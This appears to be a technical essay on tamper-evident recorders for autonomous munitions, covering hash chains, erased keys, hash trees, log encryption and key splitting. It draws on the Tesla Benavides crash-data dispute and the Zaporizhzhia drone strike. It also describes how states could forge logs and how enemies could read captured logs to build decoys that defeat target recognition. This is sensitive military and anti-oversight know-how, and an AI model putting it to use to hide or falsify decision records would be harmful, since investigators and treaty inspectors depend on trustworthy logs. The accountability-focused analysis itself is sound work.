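| China's GB 44497-2024 (DSSAD) | Similar changes of control, and collisions | Similar entries, with data on the car's motion and surroundings around a collision |

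The US rule sets the format for EDRs but does not require manufacturers to fit them. UN Regulation 157 applies to systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision. Its DSSAD data must remain readable after an impact as severe as those in the UN's standard crash tests, but does not have to survive an hour in burning fuel.

An EDR can miss a collision with a pedestrian. If a 2,000-kilogram car travelling at 60 km/h hits a 70-kilogram person and carries them along, the car slows by only

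$$60 \times \frac{70}{2{,}070} \approx 2\ \text{km/h}$$

Hitting a pedestrian typically changes a car's speed by far less than the 8 km/h threshold for recording. The UN rule therefore adds a trigger for devices that protect pedestrians, such as a pop-up bonnet, but a car without such a device may record nothing. On a weapon, a trigger based on a sudden change in speed would miss an attack that ended with a missile leaving the aircraft smoothly.

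Neither kind of recorder would have let anyone re-run the software of the Uber car in Tempe. An EDR could have shown the car's speed and braking. A DSSAD could have shown that the software was driving, but not how it classified the pedestrian. Even the longer US format records far less than a replay needs. Ten quantities, recorded 10 times a second for 20 seconds at 2 bytes each, take 4,000 bytes. The sensors on the converted Lincoln that Wang, He and colleagues measured produced about 3.3 gigabytes in the same time, more than 800,000 times as much.

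China's DSSAD standard comes closer because it includes the car's surroundings, but it records them as a list of objects that the software detected, which is an output of perception. Like the munition's logged network outputs, this list lets an investigator check only the steps after perception.

A log like the DSSAD would still be useful on a weapon. It could record when an operator allowed the software to choose targets, when the software selected one, and when anyone tried to stop it. Each entry needs perhaps 20 bytes, so the weapon can send the whole log by radio. UN Regulation 157 requires times only to the second, which is too coarse for a weapon. In Tempe, the operator took the wheel 0.18 seconds after the software planned to slow down, so a log kept to the second could have given both events the same time. The weapon's log should record times in milliseconds and number its entries,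 so that investigators can tell whether an order to break off came before or after the decision to attack.

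## Making tampering show

Investigators can rely on a weapon's log only if nobody has changed it since the flight. After the strike at the road junction, several parties might want to change it. An enemy soldier who finds the recorder could make a mistake look like a deliberate attack on a lorry driver. The contractor that wrote the software could remove an order that the software ignored. The operator's unit could remove his message widening the search area. The state that owns the weapon may want to hide both, and it has the most power over the evidence because it controls the hardware, the cryptographic keys and perhaps the wreck.

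Engineers can make a log tamper-evident, so that an investigator can detect edits, but they can't stop whoever holds the file from editing it. Detecting tampering by the enemy, the contractor or the unit is fairly easy, but detecting tampering by the state takes help from outsiders.

### Linking each entry to the one before

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry covers the entry's own data and the previous hash:

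$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\ i,\ d_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is the data in entry $i$, and $H$ is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256. Suppose the munition's log has four entries:

1. The operator widens the search area to include the junction.
2. The network scores the trucks 0.81 and 0.77.
3. The software draws 0.62 and chooses the southern truck.
4. An order to break off arrives.

If somebody changes the draw in entry 3, the investigator's recomputed $h_3$ won't match the stored one. Deleting entry 2 also causes a mismatch at $h_3$, because $h_3$ depends on $h_2$.

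But anyone can compute SHA-256, so a forger who changes entry 3 can recalculate $h_3$ and $h_4$ to make the chain consistent again. Removing entry 4 is even easier, because the first three entries remain valid and contain no sign that the order arrived.

Li used a hash chain for her robot logs and altered each of the 103 logs in four ways: changing a record, deleting one from the middle, swapping two neighbours and duplicating one. Checking the chain revealed all 412 changes. Checking a plain text log revealed none, because the program tested only whether each line was readable. The tests didn't include recalculating the hashes, as a forger would. Li acknowledges that they also don't cover removing records from the end of a log, which nobody can detect without a trusted copy of the last hash or a count of the records.

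The chain made Li's logs only 1.72% larger because her records were big, about 12.6 kilobytes each. It added about 217 bytes per record, which would make a 16-byte entry for a random draw more than 14 times as long. The munition should therefore hash its entries in batches. At 500 messages a second, a 20-minute flight produces 600,000 entries. A 32-byte hash for each entry would take up 19 megabytes, while one hash per second would take up 38 kilobytes.

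### Keys that the recorder erases

To stop a forger from recalculating the chain, the recorder can add a value that only somebody with a secret key can compute, known as a message authentication code (MAC). The obvious weakness is that a forger who captures the recorder also captures the key. In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, solved this by changing the key after every entry:

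$$z_i = \text{MAC}(A_i,\ h_i), \qquad A_{i+1} = H(A_i)$$

The recorder uses key $A_i$ to compute the code $z_i$ for entry $i$, hashes the key to get the next one, and erases the old key. Nobody knows a practical way to run a hash backwards, so a forger who seizes the recorder after entry 4 finds $A_5$ but can't work out $A_3$ or $A_4$, and so can't produce a valid code for a changed entry 3. The investigator gets the first key, $A_1$, from a computer at the base and can recompute all the others.

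The table assumes that the forger arrives after entry 4 and doesn't know the first key:

| What the forger does | Hash chain alone | Chain with erased keys | Chain, with a copy of $h_4$ held elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes entry 3 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Changes entry 3 and recalculates the later hashes | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Deletes entry 2 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Deletes entry 2, renumbers the rest and recalculates | Missed | Caught | Caught |
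| Cuts off entry 4 | Missed | Missed, unless the log should have a closing entry | Caught |
| Writes a completely new log | Missed | Caught | Caught |

Schneier and Kelsey's recorder ends each log with a closing entry. A forger who cuts entries from the end of the log can't put a new closing entry at the earlier position, because the key for that position is gone. But a munition that explodes never closes its log, so a missing closing entry doesn't prove tampering. If the current key survives, an investigator can work out how many times the recorder has hashed it, and so how many entries the log should have, but a careful forger would erase that key.

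The scheme works only if the recorder erases its old keys. Flash drives can keep old copies of data after the software overwrites it, so the recorder should keep its keys in working memory.

A more basic limitation is that anyone who can check these codes can also forge them, because both tasks require the same secret. An army that holds $A_1$ can therefore rewrite its own log. Digital signatures use a private key for signing and a public key that anyone can use for checking. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter point out that logging schemes based on shared secrets don't allow public auditing, while those based on signatures take much more computation. The munition can reduce the computation by signing one hash per second instead of 500 entries. Signatures let foreign inspectors check the log, but if the army generated the private keys, it may have kept copies and could still forge entries.

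### Proving one entry out of a million

An army may be willing to show an inspector the random draw but not the camera images. With a chain, she would need every later entry to check that the draw belongs to the log. A hash tree needs far less. The recorder hashes each entry separately to get $e_1$ to $e_4$, then hashes the results in pairs:

$$t_{12} = H(e_1, e_2), \qquad t_{34} = H(e_3, e_4), \qquad \text{root} = H(t_{12}, t_{34})$$

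Suppose the inspector holds the root. To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log, the army gives her the entry and the hashes $e_4$ and $t_{12}$. She hashes entry 3, combines the result with $e_4$ to get $t_{34}$, combines that with $t_{12}$, and compares the outcome with her root. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. For $2^{20}$ entries, about a million, the army supplies 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The munition's 600,000 entries also require 20 hashes.

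The inspector can ask for an entry by its position in the tree, so the army can't substitute a more convenient one. If the army refuses to answer, she knows which entry it is withholding.

Short entries have the same weakness as short seeds, because the inspector can hash every possibility. If entry 4 can contain only "order received" or "no order received", she needs just two attempts. The recorder should therefore add a random 128-bit number to each entry before hashing it, and the army should reveal that number only together with the entry.

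*Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) uses hash trees for small networked devices and keeps only the root in a trusted place outside the log. Its security arguments hold only if that place is secure, so somebody still has to choose a suitable one.

### Getting the newest hash off the weapon

The last column of the table has no gaps because somebody out of the forger's reach holds the newest hash. Sending 32 bytes of hash a second uses 256 bits per second, or about half a per cent of the munition's 50 kbit/s radio link. Over the ten-second dive, that is 320 bytes, which fits in the spare space in the transmission plan described earlier.

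The interval between transmissions matters because entries written after the last transmitted hash have no outside protection. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a security system for robots controlled by language models, suggests sending or signing a hash after every privileged action in a high-risk deployment, but only at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulator. The munition should send an extra hash whenever it selects a target, arms its warhead or receives an order.

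Temporary jamming causes relatively little trouble. Each hash covers everything before it, so after a five-minute interruption the munition needs to send only the newest one. That hash can't show whether an intruder who had taken over the software changed older entries during the interruption, but most people with a motive to tamper could do so only after the strike. Jamming that continues until impact is a bigger danger, because no hash covering the last minutes leaves the munition.

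Under radio silence, the army can deposit hashes only before launch, along with the commitment to the seed. If the weapon returns, somebody can deliver its last hash by hand. Schneier and Kelsey describe one version of their system that uses couriers with diskettes, and another in which somebody reads a short code over the telephone.

They also suggest that machines exchange their latest hashes and log the ones they receive. A salvo of munitions could do this over a short-range link if the commander allows it. If one munition then fails to explode, its recorder still contains hashes from the others. A forger would have to alter several logs, which is hard for a contractor but easier for an army that has recovered all of them.

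Who should hold the log's hash depends on whom the investigator distrusts. A copy of the hash at headquarters is enough to detect tampering by an enemy or a military unit. To detect tampering by a state, investigators need the hash to be held by someone the state can't give orders to, such as an ally or an international body. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes the same point about Amazon's cloud service, whose log protection requires users to trust Amazon and therefore fails if Amazon is a party to the dispute.

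A single outside holder may still not be enough. An army could keep two versions of a log and give the hash of one to an ally and the hash of the other to a court. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes this risk in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. He proposes having several independent witnesses sign each new hash before anybody accepts it. For a weapon, the ground station would have to forward hashes to these witnesses automatically and within seconds, because a delay would give the army time to prepare a different log.

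### A sealed record for treaty inspectors

In 2013, two members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed sealed records as a way to verify a treaty. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, wanted states to ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own but to go on allowing remotely controlled ones. Inspectors can't easily tell them apart, because one software setting may be the only difference. Gubrud and Altmann thought it virtually impossible to prove that no such setting exists, so they wanted each permitted weapon to leave evidence that a person had ordered the attack:

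1. The operator's console records what he sees, his hands on the controls, his commands, and identity codes for him and his commander.
2. When he orders an attack, a device on the console computes a hash of the record around that moment and stores it with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software are open to inspection, and they call the hash and time together a "use of force identifier".
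3. The console sends the identifier to a second glass box on the weapon. This box also detects the shot and stores its time, with a hash of the weapon's own data.
4. The state keeps the full records. Inspectors visit periodically to check the boxes and collect the identifiers.
5. If somebody suspects that a weapon attacked on its own, the treaty organisation asks the state for the record and compares its hash with the identifier.

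The operator's order has to come before the shot, and the identifier in the weapon's flight recorder shows that the weapon was in contact with the operator's console. But if jamming blocks the identifier, a state that obeyed the treaty may appear to have broken it.

The record also can't prove that the operator made a real decision. Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment, but an operator could still approve whatever the software suggests. If the record shows 30 approvals in a minute, an inspector would have good reason to suspect that the operator did this.

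The proposed treaty would ban the munition at the junction because its software chose the truck. Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed sealing records mainly for attacks that people control, though they would also require it for the few autonomous missile defences they would permit. The same method could seal the record of any autonomous attack. If the sealed data included everything a replay needs, inspectors could re-run the software's choice as well as see who launched the weapon.

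Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka made a similar proposal for civilian robots in 2017. They wanted robots to carry an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal state so that investigators could find out why a robot had caused an accident.

According to *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), people can trust a flight recorder because somebody other than the operator builds it, seals it and controls who opens it. Without that independence, even a tamper-evident log is more like a logbook the crew write themselves. The paper recommends combining the operator's log with measurements from a security chip that the operator didn't design. On the munition, such a chip could sign a hash of the running software, which would make it hard for the army to log one version and run another. This helps less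 if the state also makes the chips, so a treaty organisation might have to supply them.

### Secrecy, keys and staged evidence

Armies are likely to object that inspectors could learn military secrets. Gubrud and Altmann reply that the state keeps the records and discloses only what an inquiry needs, and that a stolen database of identifiers would contain nothing but "strings of gibberish". The hashes would be gibberish, but the time stamps stored with them would show when and how often a state used its weapons. Collecting the identifiers weeks later would make them less useful to an enemy. But it would also give the state weeks to tamper with the glass boxes, so inspectors would have to rely more on physical seals.

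A second objection is that the state controls the keys and can sign a false log. Outsiders can make this much harder by limiting the time available to forge one. Before launch, an inspector could send a fresh random number for the recorder to write into its first entry, so that no log prepared earlier could contain it. If the log's last hash reaches her within seconds of the strike, a different log written afterwards won't match it. The state would have to produce the false log during the flight, before it knew whether it would have anything to hide.

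Making tampering show doesn't help if a state uses a weapon it never registered, because there is no log to check. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, a later summary by Gubrud and Altmann, relies on inspections of factories, test sites and stockpiles, and on national intelligence services, to detect large violations.

The third objection is that a hash protects false data as well as true data. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) relays Kelsey's warning that cryptographic logs work only if the recording machine is still trustworthy when it writes them. If somebody replaces the camera feed with a prepared video, the hash chain will protect that video.

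A bit-exact replay can catch crude fakes, because the logged frames have to produce the logged scores, but it can't catch a state that runs the real software on a staged scene and so gets a consistent log. A camera with its own signing key would make it harder to substitute a video, though somebody could still point the camera at a screen. Investigators should therefore compare the log with evidence that the state doesn't control, such as satellite images, craters and bystanders' phone videos.

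False signals from an enemy are different from tampering with the log. If jammers gave the munition a wrong position, the log should contain that position, because the software acted on it and a replay must use the same input.

### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

All these methods assume that investigators can get the log. A court case over a Tesla crash shows what can happen when they can't. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. According to Carrier Management (2026), he bent down to look for his phone and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph into a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

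Electrek (2025) reports that the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla within about three minutes. According to Thadani and Siddiqui in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, Tesla's server confirmed that it had the data, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. A Tesla software engineer testified that somebody at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database too.

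About two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre. A technician there gave him a drive with some data, which the technician described as corrupted. The technician attested that he had never switched on the computer, but Tesla withdrew that statement after finding evidence against it. An expert for the plaintiffs explained that switching on the computer could start a software update and put the snapshot at risk.

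According to an order by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Tesla searched its storage and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. In 2024 the plaintiffs got the computer back from the Florida Highway Patrol. Tesla suggested switching it on to find out what it contained. A hacker advising the plaintiffs objected, and in October he searched a forensic copy instead. Within minutes he found the snapshot and confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its servers all along.

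The plaintiffs' lawyers believe Tesla hid the data intentionally. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. He said Tesla had no reason to hide the snapshot because it helped the defence. In the video the hacker made from the snapshot, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. Tesla argued that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs argued that the car failed to warn him that the road was ending.

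Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla's failure to produce the data was intentional, but she ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions suggestions of deleted data in its discussion of the punitive award.

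Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial, partly because it thought evidence about its data handling had prejudiced the jury. Tesla noted in its motion that Bloom had found too little connection between that handling and the victims' injuries. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. In November, Tesla was urging an appeals court to overturn it, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs maintain that the jury heard enough evidence (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

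A hash chain would not have prevented this dispute, which was about whether the data existed and who had it. If the car had automatically sent a hash of the snapshot to the police, Tesla could hardly have concluded that there was no snapshot, and the plaintiffs could have shown that the recovered copy was genuine. But somebody would still have had to keep the snapshot itself.

An army should decide before any incident who will take custody of the recorder and its data. The recorder should keep its copy until an independent custodian confirms receiving the complete data, because a reply from the manufacturer's server is not enough. Anyone who recovers a recorder should copy its memory before switching it on, and should log every handover. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) advises drivers to ask their insurer to hold the wrecked car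 until somebody has established what happened.

Investigators also need a way to read what they recover. The plaintiffs succeeded because they found someone who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart. He told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access, and that he could not extract the data if the crash happened today.

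## Protecting the record when the platform is captured

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone on its way to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, Ukrainian officials said the drone's Nvidia computer was not encrypted, so specialists could read its terrain images and the code specifying its targets.

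Those files helped to explain three deaths, and Ukraine's air defences could use them against the next drone. An army that equips its weapons for deterministic replay has a bigger problem, because an enemy who captures a log detailed enough to explain a weapon's decisions can also use it to learn how the weapon works.

### What the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia shows

The New York Times published an investigation of the strike on 24 August. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the grounds for calling the drone autonomous, and a recording of the flight is not among them:

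| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna for an operator, and no radio signals from the group of about six drones | Nobody steered the drone by radio | Whether it was searching for a target or flying to a fixed point |
| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer | The drone could run recognition software | Whether the software was working that day |
| Stored terrain images | The drone could navigate by comparing them with the ground below | The route it flew |
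| Code specifying kinds of target | Its makers wanted it to find and attack such objects | Whether it had found one, and with what score |

The missing antennas would prove little on their own, because some Russian drones trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio. The stored code is much better evidence, since a drone that a person steers by cable doesn't need a list of targets.

The crash site doesn't show how the drone was guided, because the drone hit the wall before it reached the petrol station, and one flying to programmed coordinates could have done the same. Most accounts say the target was probably propane tanks. Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* reports that the recovered computers seemed able to recognise several types of target, including petrol stations.

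It's also unclear which wreck supplied which evidence. Meduza attributes the unencrypted computer to the drone that struck the city. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* mentions modules from this attack and from intact test drones, while The Insider refers to computers in the wreckage of other drones. The Times photographed the modules in two wrecks, but its article doesn't show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people. Evidence from one wreck may not apply to another, even if both drones are the same model. The drone that killed the three people was a Molniya, a mass-produced Russian model, and Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* describes another Molniya without an antenna that carried a different computer board.

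All of this comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, and Outlook India (2026) notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed it. The evidence is strong that no operator guided the drone by radio, and fairly strong that its makers meant it to choose its own aim point. The evidence is weak on whether the drone had chosen anything before it hit the wall. A 1,300-byte decision record like the munition's could have shown whether it had.

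Analysts have judged other Russian drones in the same way. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* calls the V2U drone "likely" fully autonomous because it lacks the radio parts an operator would need, has a capable computer and seemed to select targets independently in combat. This goes further than CSIS's finding, reported in April, that there was no full autonomy on the battlefield.

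### What an enemy can learn from a log

Almost everything an investigator needs for a replay is also useful to an enemy:

| In the log | What the investigator does with it | What an enemy could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Routes and launch points | Checks where the munition was and what it passed | Attack the launch crew, or put defences along the route |
| Camera frames and network scores | Re-runs the recognition software | Work out at what distance, or in how much smoke, recognition fails |
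| Target classes | Compares them with the mission order | Disguise those objects or build decoys |
| Decision thresholds, such as the 0.05 margin | Checks the choice between the trucks | Design a decoy that scores just high enough |
| Software versions | Loads the right software | Identify other munitions with the same weakness |
| The seed | Recomputes the random draws | Predict the choices of any munition with the same seed |

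Knowing the target classes can be enough to devise a cheap defence. Tom's Hardware reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, but doesn't say whether the recovered code gave them the idea.

Much of this information goes out of date. Researchers at a Ukrainian defence ministry institution told The Kyiv Independent (*Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones*, 2026) that they usually need four to six months to develop an effective countermeasure, while Russia can modify its drones again after two or three. So an army that refuses to show inspectors a log today may have much less reason to refuse in a year. The reason remains if the log reveals a weakness that updates don't fix, such as a camera that performs badly in smoke.

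The seed is the easiest item to make harmless. If every flight has its own seed, as recommended earlier, a captured seed reveals only the decisions of a munition that is no longer flying.

### The RQ-170 and the explosive boat

Outsiders can rarely check what a captor claims to have read. Iran captured an RQ-170, an American stealth reconnaissance drone, in December 2011. The following April, General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of Iran's Revolutionary Guard said that his experts had overcome its codes and passwords and decoded its data, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran's cyber prowess*.

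The Aviationist (2012) lists the four details he offered as proof. Parts of the drone went to California in October 2010 for technical work. The drone flew in Kandahar, Afghanistan, that November and developed faults. In December it went to an airfield near Los Angeles for tests. It later flew over Osama bin Laden's hideout in Pakistan.

This is weak evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran says it has taken data from U.S. drone* (2012) points out that US officials had said little about this aircraft's history, so readers couldn't check the first three details. The flight over bin Laden's hideout would have been easy to guess, because newspapers had reported in 2011 that the US used drones of this type to watch him. Even correct dates could have come from a maintenance label or an informant rather than the drone's memory.

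In December 2012, Hajizadeh again claimed that Iran had decoded all the data, this time adding that the drone had never flown over Iranian nuclear sites (Associated Press, 2012). Iran also aired footage that it said came from the drone (The Christian Science Monitor, *Iran airs footage allegedly from captured US drone*). Real footage would be better evidence than dates if it showed something Iran could not have filmed itself.

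According to PRI's *Iran says it 'cracked' codes of downed American stealth drone* (2012), American officials doubted that Iran could extract much because the drone had technology to minimise the intelligence on board. The officials had their own reasons to play down the loss, however. If Hajizadeh's dates did come from the drone's memory, it was carrying records more than a year old when it went down. Ground crews can prevent this by copying the log after each flight, checking the copy and then clearing the drone's memory. Investigators lose nothing as long as the army keeps the copy.

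The evidence about a Houthi explosive boat is better, at least for the hardware. United Arab Emirates (UAE) forces fighting the Houthis in Yemen showed the captured boat to Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons. It had a home-made guidance computer with commercial navigation parts. The organisation's *Anatomy of a ‘Drone Boat’* (2017) found that some components came from Iran or through Iranian channels, but that this did not necessarily show direct Iranian involvement in building the boat. The hull came from a company in the UAE, so the origin of a part is weak evidence of who assembled the weapon.

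Western diplomats independently confirmed the boat's origin, according to Legion Magazine, but the circumstances of its capture remained unclear. That uncertainty matters more for the computer than for the hull, because a captor can add coordinates to a file without leaving a visible trace. Stored coordinates could show where somebody planned to send the boat, which no engine or antenna can, but an outside investigator should give little weight to files from a captured computer unless the weapon signed them or somebody independent copied them early.

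### Logging less

Logging less is the most reliable protection, because nobody can read data that the weapon never stored. It also hinders the investigator most, because she can't read that data either. Without the camera frames, for example, she couldn't re-run the network.

Designers should start with the items the army already has at home. The mission order, the seed and the full version manifest can stay there, with only a hash of each on board. Short items again need a random number added before hashing. The investigator loses nothing if the army keeps its files and gives her access to them.

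Leaving out the route is harder. Deleting only the launch point achieves little, because an enemy can trace the flight back from the position fixes or recognise places in the video. The recorder would have to discard both for the whole journey and begin its full log from a checkpoint near the target. The investigator could then replay the attack, but she couldn't tell whether false position signals had sent the munition to the wrong junction.

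### Encrypting the log so that the weapon can't read it

With ordinary encryption, the same key locks and unlocks the data, so the munition would carry the key to its own log. Public-key encryption avoids this. The army generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one at home and installs only the public one, which can lock data but can't unlock it. Every second, the recorder does the following:

1. It generates a fresh random key $K_i$ and uses the public key to make a locked copy, $w_i$.
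2. It encrypts that second's data, $d_i$, with a fast ordinary cipher:

$$c_i = E_{K_i}(d_i)$$

3. It stores $c_i$ and $w_i$, and erases $K_i$ and the unencrypted data.

The investigator opens $w_i$ with the private key to get $K_i$, then decrypts $c_i$. A captor who has the whole munition can't do this, though he might find data from the last second that the recorder had not yet encrypted.

An enemy can keep a captured log for decades, so designers should choose a public-key method that cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers. With ML-KEM, the US standard for such methods, each locked key is about 1.1 kilobytes at the middle security level. A 20-minute flight needs 1,200 of them, or 1.3 megabytes, which is negligible next to a 13-gigabyte replay record. The ordinary cipher, AES, uses most of the computation. Without special hardware it takes 31 processor cycles per byte, as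 given earlier, so encrypting 11 megabytes a second would take about 340 million cycles a second, a third of a 1-gigahertz processor core. The recorder should therefore have a chip with AES built in.

The random keys must not come from the generator that the munition uses for its decisions. Each new key would use up draws and shift the later ones, and anyone who learned the seed could recompute the keys. A hardware random source avoids both problems. Its output is the only randomness that the log should leave out, because the keys never influence a decision.

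Encryption makes a damaged log harder to read, which is why ICAO forbids it for the civil aircraft discussed earlier. If the recorder used a single key for the whole flight, a few damaged bytes in the encrypted copy of that key could make all 13 gigabytes unreadable. If it used a new key every second, the same damage would make only one second of the log unreadable. The recorder can also store each encrypted key in several places.

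The munition also can't reload a checkpoint from its own log if its computer restarts in flight. It would need a separate copy that it can read, which a captor might also be able to read. Designers can limit this copy to the few values needed to continue flying, such as position and mode.

Encryption doesn't authenticate the log either, because anyone who finds the public key can encrypt false records with it. The recorder still needs the hash chain and erased keys described in the last section. It should hash the encrypted data rather than the original, so that inspectors can check that a log is complete without being able to read it.

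### Who can open it

The main drawback for the investigator is that she depends on whoever holds the private key. The army might lose it while the munitions are in storage, or refuse to use it. A commander who needs an answer by tomorrow morning also can't wait a week for a key from the capital.

An army can reduce these risks by splitting the key among several custodians. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The army picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line

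$$f(x) = 7 + 5x$$

It gives the custodians one point each: $f(1) = 12$, $f(2) = 17$ and $f(3) = 22$. Two points determine the line, so the custodians with 12 and 22 can work out the slope, $(22 - 12)/2 = 5$, and then the key, $12 - 5 = 7$. One point alone fits a line through any key. (Real systems use very large numbers and wrap them around at a fixed prime, so that the size of a share gives no hint.)

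If the custodians are the army, an ally and an international body, no single outsider can open the log and the army can't block an inquiry by itself. But the ally and the international body could open it together without the army's consent, an arrangement many armies would reject. If opening the log always requires the army's share, the army can again block an inquiry by itself.

That veto matters most when the victims have the wreckage. If Russia had encrypted everything on its drones with a key held in Moscow, the Ukrainian specialists would have learned little except that the drones had a camera and a computer and were missing some antennas. Hindustan Times observes that an agreement banning weapons that choose their own targets but allowing less autonomous ones would need this kind of evidence. It therefore seems reasonable to ask in the treaty talks for an independent custodian with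 a share of the key.

The separate keys let the army disclose only part of the log. Suppose the driver's country holds the wreck and its encrypted log. The army can hand over the ten keys for the ten seconds around the munition's choice of target and keep the other 1,190. With a suitable cipher, a wrong key fails to decrypt the log, so the victims' expert would notice if the army gave her one. She could also see if the army withheld the key for the second in which the munition chose its target.

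### Why the model stays exposed

The munition only has to write its log, but it has to read its neural network's weights for every frame, 30 times a second. While the network is running, the weights are in working memory, unencrypted so that the processor can use them. Existing methods of computing on encrypted data are far too slow for a vision network on a drone.

The same is true of the terrain images, the target classes and the thresholds. Everything the Ukrainian specialists reportedly read belonged to this group, so encrypting the log would not have hidden any of it.

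Designers can encrypt the stored copy of the model, but the munition then needs the key to start. A drone without an antenna can't receive the key in flight, so the launch crew could load it just before take-off into working memory, which normally loses its contents when the power fails. This would make it much harder to read the model from a dud with a dead battery. However, the munition could no longer load its software if the computer restarted in flight, and this method would not protect the model in a munition that was still running.

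It's safer to assume that an enemy will eventually read the model, and to limit what one captured munition reveals. A mission against rocket launchers doesn't need a network that also recognises radars and bridges, and the terrain images need only cover the planned route and a margin for error. Removing the rest doesn't hinder an investigation if the army keeps the exact version that flew, but the army has to test every version of the network.

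### Tamper-resistant hardware

A tamper-resistant chip stores keys and uses them on request without ever releasing them. Many such chips erase their keys when they detect that somebody has opened the case. In the munition, the chip could store the model's key and the key that signs the log.

If the warhead fails and the nose crumples, the case may split and trigger the chip's tamper protection, which erases its keys just when an investigator needs them. Designers should therefore never make reading the log depend on a secret stored in the chip. Public-key encryption avoids this because the key that decrypts the log is never on board. If the chip loses its signing key, the recorder can't sign new entries, but anyone can still check the old ones.

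Secret hardware designs also slow honest investigators. The Ukrainian researchers told The Kyiv Independent that reconstructing a Russian technology can take months or years, and that some components are nearly impossible to understand without proprietary information, which manufacturers often won't share. Russia had scratched the markings off some chips, which delayed identification but didn't prevent it. An army's own investigators could have the same trouble with a sealed chip, so the manufacturer should deposit the chip's documentation along with the software.

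### Erasing data when the weapon is lost

The munition would need 130 seconds to overwrite a 13-gigabyte record at 100 megabytes a second. If the record is encrypted, the munition can instead erase the 32-byte key in well under a millisecond, which makes the record unreadable to everyone.

Deciding when to erase the data is harder. A weapon without a radio link can't receive an order to erase, so it has to detect that it is lost. An impact sensor would miss a soft landing. The Kyiv Independent describes a Geran-3, a Russian jet-powered attack drone, that ran out of fuel and came down in sand without exploding. Ukrainian researchers now have it intact. A more sensitive trigger would catch such cases but also erase the data after a hard landing at the weapon's own base.

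Crashes and duds are also the events that most need investigating, and often the only ones that leave a readable recorder. An army whose weapons erase their logs after a failed attack may appear to be hiding something. Courts sometimes infer that destroyed evidence would have hurt the party that destroyed it, and a rule that erases logs automatically is only a partial defence. The defence is stronger if the army adopted the rule before the flight and applies it to every weapon.

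Designers can avoid most of this conflict by erasing only what the weapon can read: the model, the terrain images and the mission settings. The army has copies of all three, and their hashes are in the log. The encrypted log can stay, because a captor can't read it. The army's investigator then loses little except the chance to check whether a fault had damaged the model in memory, but an outsider loses much more. In Zaporizhzhia, this rule would have erased the terrain images and the target code.

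### Sending the record out early

The munition can also transmit its most important data before capture, though its small radio link can't carry enough to replay the whole flight. Once the ground station confirms that it has received part of the data, the munition can delete its own copy of that part. But this leaves the investigator with only one copy, and there is little reason to do it if the log is encrypted.

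Munitions in a salvo could pass encrypted records to each other, so that if only one survives, it still holds the records of all of them. Some Russian drones already relay video and control signals through one another, according to The Kyiv Independent. Capturing a munition wouldn't help the enemy read these records, because no munition carries the private key.

Transmitting the log can warn the defenders. Mediafax reports that most Ukrainian detectors look for control signals, so a drone that transmits nothing is practically invisible to them. The army has to decide whether the log is worth the risk of detection. The munition could stay silent on the way in and send its log only once the dive has begun, when a warning would come too late to help much.

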